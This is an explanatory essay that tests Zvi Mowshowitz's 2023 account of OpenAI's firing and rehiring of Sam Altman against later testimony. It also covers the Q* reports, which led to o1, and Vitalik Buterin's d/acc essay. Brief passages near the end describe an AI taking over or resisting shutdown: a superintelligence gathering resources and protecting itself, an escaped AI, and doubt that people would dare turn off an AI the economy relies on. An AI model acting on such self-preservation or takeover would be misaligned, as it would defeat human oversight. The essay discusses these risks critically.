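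One reader thought the four should have called a meeting of all six, announced what they intended and asked Altman and Brockman to talk them out of it. The reader suspected they had not dared, because Altman would have won one of them over. Sutskever later confirmed much of this under oath. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he kept his complaints from Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". As a result, nobody tested the complaints against Altman's answers before the vote.

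### Where the move against Altman began

Mowshowitz's largest error was about who started the effort to remove Altman. He described Sutskever as the swing vote whose willingness to "cooperate" let the other three board members act, and he gave Murati no role in causing the firing.

The later evidence came largely from Musk v. Altman, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for "at least a year", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony*. He would not call it planning, because it was not feasible while most directors were friendly to Altman, though it became feasible when some of them left. He had therefore been considering it since roughly the autumn of 2022, long before Toner's paper came out.

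Sutskever also wrote a 52-page memo after he had talked to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo and at least one of them had asked him for evidence. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever sent it to the three directors as a disappearing email, along with a similar memo on Brockman. When Musk's lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate, he answered, "Termination." Toner also testified that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

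Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots in the memo. The *New York Times* had first reported her role in March 2024, saying she had taken concerns about Altman to directors in October 2023. She denied approaching them and said she had only answered their questions, with criticism Altman had already heard. Mowshowitz thought then that both versions could be technically true. But he found it hard to believe that the board had acted mainly to avoid losing her and Sutskever, since firing Altman risked losing many more people.

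He changed his mind a year later because of an article by Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter whose biography of Altman came out in 2025. In *OpenAI #12: Battle of the Board Redux*, he accepted that Murati had been a key source and that the directors had counted on her support. He still wrote that the story he had put together "has been confirmed", which was true of some parts but not of his earlier view of Murati's role.

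By November 2025 he had gone further, writing that Sutskever and Murati "came at the king". This fits Sutskever well, but although Murati gave the board much of its case, it isn't clear that she wanted Altman fired. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she complained in recorded testimony of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She also testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

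### The attempt to remove Toner

Later evidence supports Mowshowitz's inference that Altman tried to get Toner off the board. Hagey reports that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave, and that McCauley had said no such thing. Mowshowitz considers this lie alone sufficient grounds for firing Altman.

Altman has admitted part of this. In March 2024 he apologised for not having shown "more grace and care" when he believed a former director was harming OpenAI. A person familiar with his view had already told the *New Yorker* that Altman had been ham-fisted but had not tried to manipulate the board.

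Altman's annoyance with Toner was also less eccentric than Mowshowitz made it sound. Sutskever testified that he thought her paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that at one point he had told Altman he supported removing her. In 2023, one LessWrong reader could not imagine any board tolerating public criticism from a member, while others replied that their own organisations encouraged it.

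Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. The dispute may explain the timing of the firing better than its cause. Sutskever had waited until there were enough votes to remove Altman, and Altman's move against Toner threatened to take one away.

### Honesty or safety

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the firing for the new board, conducting dozens of interviews and collecting more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust between the previous board and Altman, and that the board's public statement had accurately given its reasons. The firm also found that concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors were not the cause.

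Mowshowitz doubted that this had been a real investigation. Two of the new directors, Taylor and Summers, oversaw it, as OpenAI (2023) had announced. Someone the firm interviewed told the *Washington Post* that it had offered no way to share information confidentially. The full report has never appeared. A *New Yorker* investigation of April 2026 by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Mowshowitz discussed in *OpenAI #16: A History and a Proposal*, described the inquiry as narrow and aimed at acquitting Altman. These are good reasons to discount the summary where it favours him, but weaker reasons to doubt that the old board had stated its motives honestly, because the new board had little to gain by conceding that. Taylor told reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

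The specific complaints that have since come out mostly concern what Altman told the board or kept from it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* lists several of them:

- He told directors that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved one.
- He did not tell them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.
- He personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, to their surprise. He said that he did not profit from it.

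Toner added in a 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

Mowshowitz had named none of these incidents in November 2023. Most of the grounds he listed were business decisions, such as price cuts and lobbying, and there is little later evidence that these influenced the board. The chip venture may be an exception, since the *New York Times* reported that directors thought Altman had not been forthcoming about it. But Mowshowitz was right that the board's case consisted of many small pieces, with no single decisive one. Farrow and Marantz also found no single piece of conclusive proof in the memos, only what Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

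In November 2025 Mowshowitz wrote that the fight was mostly about ordinary business problems, not safety, and that he had said so at the time. But his post of 22 November 2023 described a fight over OpenAI's control and direction, between Altman, who wanted to move quickly, and directors who wanted more caution. The later account is closer to the evidence, though perhaps too simple. Two of the complaints were about safety reviews, and a board cannot oversee safety if it can't trust what it is told about those reviews. McCauley testified, according to Piedmont Exedra, that such doubts were growing when the stakes "were going to get a lot higher".

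### Silence and brinkmanship

According to Hagey's reporting, the directors kept quiet about their reasons to protect Murati, who had given them much of their information. Mowshowitz had not considered this explanation. He pointed out in 2025 that it cannot explain why they did not tell Murati herself their reasons, even while asking her to run the company. She then turned against them, and most of the staff backed Altman.

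Sutskever confirmed that Toner had made the remark about destroying the company. He testified that executives had told the board OpenAI would not survive without Altman and that its destruction would violate its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission, and he remembered her saying it even more directly than that. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought she was definitely wrong at the time. He said he signed the staff letter to keep the company from being destroyed.

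So the two sides were not equally willing to lose the company. WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected the firing to destabilise OpenAI, and they gave way once it did. Mowshowitz stopped treating the two sides as equally willing in 2025, when he wrote that Altman had been willing to burn down OpenAI and the board had not. Altman disputes the claim about him. He told the *New Yorker* that he had been ready to accept the firing until others fought back, although he also described setting up a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house that day.

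### How strong the case against Altman is

Mowshowitz has become much harsher since he wrote that there were no villains. In 2025 he argued that if Hagey's facts were right, any responsible board would have voted to remove Altman. He wrote that the directors either had a duty to fire him or were lying about what happened. He had also asked Claude, which agreed, though a reader wondered how often such a question gets a "no".

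Another possibility is that the directors honestly believed claims that were partly wrong. Sutskever's cross-examination makes this a real concern. His memo said that Altman had lied to Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Sutskever had heard this only from her. He had not asked the lawyer whose opinion was in question, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He had also passed on her account of why Altman left his previous job at the start-up investor Y Combinator without checking it. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Hagey reported that the lawyer denied having given the advice Altman described, so the accusation about the safety review may well be true. But WilmerHale found that the board had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns.

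Altman told the jury in May 2026 that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He blamed misunderstandings and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, has said that history will find Altman no more flawed than anyone else. Mowshowitz thinks that is clearly wrong, and the number of former colleagues who have described the same behaviour under oath supports his view. Still, Mowshowitz wrote in late 2025 that he would not swap Altman for a generic replacement executive.

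WilmerHale concluded that the board had been free to fire Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary's origins make it suspect on this point, but the position is not absurd, since Murati had seen much of that conduct at first hand and wanted him to keep the job.

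## Altman's return, the Q* reports and Buterin's essay

OpenAI's new board took over at the end of November 2023. Mowshowitz collected the official statements in *OpenAI: Altman Returns* on November 30 and wrote that nothing in them should surprise readers of his earlier posts. He still did not know whether the three directors, Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, would supervise Altman or ever tell the public why the old board had fired him.

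### Reading the statements

Altman thanked almost everyone, including the directors who had removed him. Mowshowitz called this classy and smart, since Altman could be generous while other people spread the hostility. Altman put research and safety first, then products, then rebuilding the board. Mowshowitz thought this was as good as such a statement could be, but that people would have to watch whether Altman kept his promises.

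Altman also wrote that his leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me". Mowshowitz took this literally and concluded that OpenAI would have been fine if everyone involved had chosen to carry on without Altman. A reader replied that bosses say such things to be nice, and that nobody else would be as good at raising money. The reader had the better argument, since Mowshowitz himself wrote later in the same post that OpenAI's valuation would not have survived losing Altman in this way.

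Taylor, the new chairman, promised a larger and more diverse board, a better governance structure, and an independent committee of directors to oversee a review of recent events. Mowshowitz wanted stronger wording about the review, and thought its weakness made it more likely that the new board would not get a true explanation or would not share one. Taylor had described the review as a way to "further stabilize" the company, had called a committee of the board "independent", and had not promised to publish anything. Mowshowitz's suspicion was correct, since OpenAI released only a summary of the findings of the law firm that conducted the review.

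He also guessed that Taylor was new to questions of AI safety and did not yet know what was at stake. He thought Summers's statement had "exactly zero content". Summers's talk of America losing its lead to China had worried him a week earlier.

Toner resigned on 29 November. She wrote that the decision to fire Altman had been about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". Mowshowitz thought this hinted at some additional details. He did not point out that it also contradicted his own list of facts from 20 November, in which he had written that the board felt Altman was moving too fast.

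### Could a board still fire Altman?

Altman had often told people not to trust him because the board could fire him. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about existential risk, concluded from the crisis that "we now know the board *can't* fire him".

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed. He thought the crisis had shown only that the staff trusted Altman enough to resist the board when it gave them no good reasons. Nobody had tested whether they would have accepted a well-explained firing, so he thought people should not greatly lower their estimate of the board's power.

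Mowshowitz agreed, writing "Quite so." He thought the old directors had handled Altman's firing badly and lacked the standing to make it succeed. He did not expect Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo to fire Altman again, but predicted that if they did, they would handle it very differently and get a different result. He also agreed that a board must force a confrontation with a chief executive who has made it unable to supervise him, even if nothing else is wrong, because otherwise outsiders will believe in a check that does not exist.

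Murati's later testimony gives Bensinger some support, since she turned against the directors after asking them for a fuller justification and not getting one. In his roundup of 23 November, Mowshowitz had imagined a firing that went better, in which the board not only made its case but also added respected new members at the same time and waited until employees had finished selling shares in a planned sale. The timing matters because employees stood to lose a lot of money if the sale collapsed. Ord's worry is still serious if a board has to wait for a convenient moment to act.

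Mowshowitz raised a similar worry in that roundup. The directors met "an avalanche of pressure from all sides" even though they had not tried to switch off any existing system. He asked what would happen if people one day needed to turn off an AI that the whole economy relied on, and whether anyone would dare to try.

### How his questions turned out

Mowshowitz asked whether Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team together, would get the resources they needed. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but *Fortune* later reported that the team never received it. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mowshowitz had hoped that Altman would use his newly secure position to voluntarily make safety commitments that required sacrifice, though he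 considered this unlikely.

Mowshowitz called Emmett Shear a "clearly great consensus pick" for OpenAI's board. He was more doubtful about Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham because Altman might steer him too easily. OpenAI chose neither. In March 2024 it appointed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a lawyer; and Fidji Simo, who ran the delivery company Instacart. Altman also returned to the board, as Mowshowitz had expected. Mowshowitz complained that none of the three newcomers seemed to understand the technology or had ever expressed a view on existential risk, and he asked for at least one technical expert besides Altman. That August OpenAI added Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies how to make AI systems safe and hard to attack. Summers resigned in November 2025, after Congress released his correspondence with the sex offender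 Jeffrey Epstein.

**The board as a check on Altman.** The new directors have shown little public sign of restraining Altman. Mowshowitz had urged them to investigate the experience of Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. Labenz found the testing badly organised and took his concerns to the old board, which by Mowshowitz's account had gone months without access to the model. OpenAI did not mention the episode in its summary of the review. Mowshowitz acknowledged that OpenAI might have kept the testing small to avoid alarming the world about GPT-4's abilities, but he thought the testing was woefully inadequate even for a company that only wanted to ship a product.

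In November 2023 Mowshowitz wrote that Taylor's promise to "enhance" OpenAI's governance structure could mean exactly what the company needed, or a rubber stamp. In December 2024 the board announced a plan for the nonprofit to give up control of the business. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it decided that the nonprofit would keep control. That October the business became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft's stake, and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

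The nonprofit also kept a safety committee, led by Kolter, that can stop the release of a model. The strongest check on the restructuring came from two state officials whom Mowshowitz had not mentioned. Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment that directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, when deciding safety and security questions. A board still has the formal power to dismiss Altman, but nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so the Foundation is not very independent of the business it controls.

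OpenAI's share sale went ahead at the price agreed before the crisis, which valued the company at $86 billion. Gary Marcus said that it had never been worth that much. Mowshowitz replied that he would happily invest at that price if he were able to and thought it ethical. In October 2025 employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion, almost six times as high. Mowshowitz had also argued that private valuations are rather arbitrary and depend on the story everyone tells, and this applies to the later figure too. But he was clearly right that the shares were worth buying at the $86 billion valuation, since an investor could have sold them later at a large profit.

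### Q*

On 22 November, just after the deal for Altman's return, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before it fired him, warning of a discovery that they thought could threaten humanity. Reuters had not seen the letter, but its sources called it one of several reasons for the board's decision. They connected it with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which could reportedly solve mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren, given enough computing power.

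The name Q* suggested Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. In Q-learning, the program estimates how much reward will follow from each possible action in each situation, then corrects the estimate based on what happens. The researcher Nathan Lambert guessed that the star came from A*, a well-known algorithm for finding the shortest path.

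In his roundup the next day, Mowshowitz thought the reported results were not frightening in themselves but could point to something frightening later. If Altman had hidden them from the board, that could have been part of his alleged lack of candour. But *The Verge* had already reported denials from several sources, and a prediction market that Mowshowitz cited gave the Reuters story a 29% chance of being substantially true. He decided to wait for more information.

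By 30 November Mowshowitz had concluded that Q* was real but had played no substantive part in the firing, and he left it out of *OpenAI: Altman Returns*. He gave no new evidence for this conclusion, but later evidence supports him. The law firm's review ruled out concerns about the pace of development as a cause, and Sutskever's memo to the directors was about Altman's honesty. Mowshowitz was also right to bet against a rumour that Q* had broken a standard form of encryption.

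He had more trouble seeing why the project mattered. He asked GPT-4 about the technique but still could not understand how it would scale, or why success at school mathematics would be scary or promising. "I'm confused all around," he wrote. "Missing something." He added that he did not want to accidentally work out a dangerous idea in public.

Nvidia researcher Jim Fan suggested that OpenAI was copying AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go through self-play and search. Mowshowitz commented that if Fan was right, it was probably crucial that mathematics problems have definite right answers. A computer can check such answers, so a model can practise on huge numbers of problems without a person grading each attempt.

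Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed the Q* project Strawberry, and that September the company released the result as o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write out a long line of reasoning before answering. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, against 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous best model. In July 2025 a later experimental model reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Fan seems to have been wrong about the details, since OpenAI's description of o1 doesn't include a separate search like AlphaGo's.

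Q* was a major advance, even though the rumours about it were mostly wrong. Mowshowitz was sensible about the rumours and didn't claim to understand the technique.

### Buterin's case for defensive technology

The roundup of 30 November took its title from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Three days earlier he had published *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay of about 10,000 words. It responded to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted to speed up technology in general and rejected most reasons for caution. Andreessen's views were close to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement for developing technology as fast as possible.

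Buterin agreed that technology had done enormous good and that even a decade's delay could do great harm. But he argued that the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed, and that markets alone would not lead to the right direction. For example, the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it.

He called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. It means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, especially without relying on a central authority. One of his examples is protection against airborne disease. Better ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet light would slow the spread of any new virus, and automatic monitoring would detect it early. Within a month, local manufacturers could make an open-source vaccine that people could take as a nasal spray. A society with these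 defences would have much less need for lockdowns and mandates. Buterin applied the same reasoning to computer security, where better protection means less need to spy on people to catch hackers.

Buterin described AI as a new type of mind, unlike most inventions, which are tools. He thought it could overtake human intelligence and become the dominant species on Earth. Almost any goal would give such a mind reasons to gather resources and protect itself, which could put it in conflict with people. He argued that most disasters would leave some survivors to rebuild, but a hostile superintelligence might leave none.

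Buterin also feared what people could do with AI. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse orders, and he argued that automated armies and surveillance would remove this limit on their power.

Buterin distrusted any plan that relied on a few people using great power wisely, and this also shaped his view of OpenAI. He called its governance "an abject failure" because a tiny, unaccountable board had acted on secret information. (He wrote that the board had five members, but it had six.) Mowshowitz also blamed the directors for their secrecy, but he wanted a stronger board that could fire the chief executive without being forced to reverse the decision.

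### Where Mowshowitz agreed and where he doubted

Mowshowitz said he agreed almost entirely with d/acc for technologies other than AI. He endorsed the sections on building resilient supply chains, preventing pandemics, protecting privacy, and using prediction markets to help people work out what is true. He also accepted Buterin's point that decentralised systems reward helpful behaviour well but deal badly with actions that harm other people.

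On AI, he thought Buterin had stated the problem excellently and not solved it. Buterin himself found serious faults in the two usual proposals for superintelligence:

- **One organisation builds it first.** This could turn the organisation into a world government. Buterin ran nine polls across three platforms, and in every one a majority preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting a single group have it. Mowshowitz answered that the same choice would still be there ten years later.
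- **Many groups build it and balance one another.** Buterin doubted that the balance would last, because even in Ethereum it had taken deliberate effort to stop one program from running most of the network. Mowshowitz went further. He had never seen anyone explain how such a world could be stable and acceptable, even if every AI did what its owner wanted, because competition would push people to hand over more and more power.

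Buterin explained why balance is fragile in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice. If all AI systems grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. If that rate rises as systems improve, a small lead widens. Suppose each system improves at a rate proportional to the square of its capability. A system that starts at 1.1 will reach 110 by the time a rival that started at 1 reaches 10.

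Buterin himself proposed building AI that works closely with people and eventually merging with it, first through brain-computer interfaces and later perhaps by running human minds on computers. Merging would let people keep up with machines that think a thousand times faster. Mowshowitz called merging a confused concept that nobody had thought through. He wrote that it would be amazing to develop only AI that complements people, but asked how everyone would agree to that, particularly without coercion, when every competitive pressure favoured AI that replaces people.

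This objection is strong because d/acc mostly tells people what to build. A company that follows the advice makes the world safer, but it does not stop a less careful company from building a superintelligence. Defensive technology could still help if progress is slow enough for defenders to keep up. One LessWrong reader argued that if extra computing power brings diminishing returns, people who control most of the world's computers could defeat an escaped AI with weaker systems they trust. Another thought that AI might favour attackers anyway, since it is easier to train a system to manipulate people than to protect them from manipulation.

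Mowshowitz reported that reaction to the essay seemed universally positive. The economist Tyler Cowen and even Andreessen recommended it, and Roberts (2023) praised its author in the *Fortune* article *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*. Readers on LessWrong were less united. One could not find a clear set of principles in 10,000 words, and asked others to summarise d/acc in a paragraph without looking at each other's answers. Another noted that people had fixed the environmental problems in Buterin's examples years after they appeared, which would be no help if the first failure killed everyone.

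### Buterin since 2023

Buterin later moved towards Mowshowitz's position. In January 2025 he proposed making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. He also described controls built into industrial computer chips that would let governments carry out a "soft pause", cutting the world's available computing power by 90–99% (ChainCatcher, *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"*, 2025). He favoured the pause only if liability proved too weak. But such a pause would centrally control what people may build, and by including it he accepted that defensive technology might not be enough.

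Buterin has continued to emphasize human agency. In *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (2026), he objected to the goal of automating everything as fast as possible and wanted AI to be a "bicycle for the mind", a machine that adds to a person's own effort. That May, in Buterin, Dew and Pande's *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (2026), he discussed "sanctuary technology", systems that keep people safe and help them coordinate without taking away their freedom.

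In March 2026 Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc under the name Beff Jezos, on a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast from Andreessen's investment firm. They argued about whether anyone can steer technological progress and whether AI should slow down. Buterin's main concern was that AI would concentrate power, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, while Verdon held that accelerating technology broadly was the best protection against monopoly. Verdon's answer depends on many competitors staying roughly level, and Buterin and Mowshowitz had both doubted in 2023 that they would.
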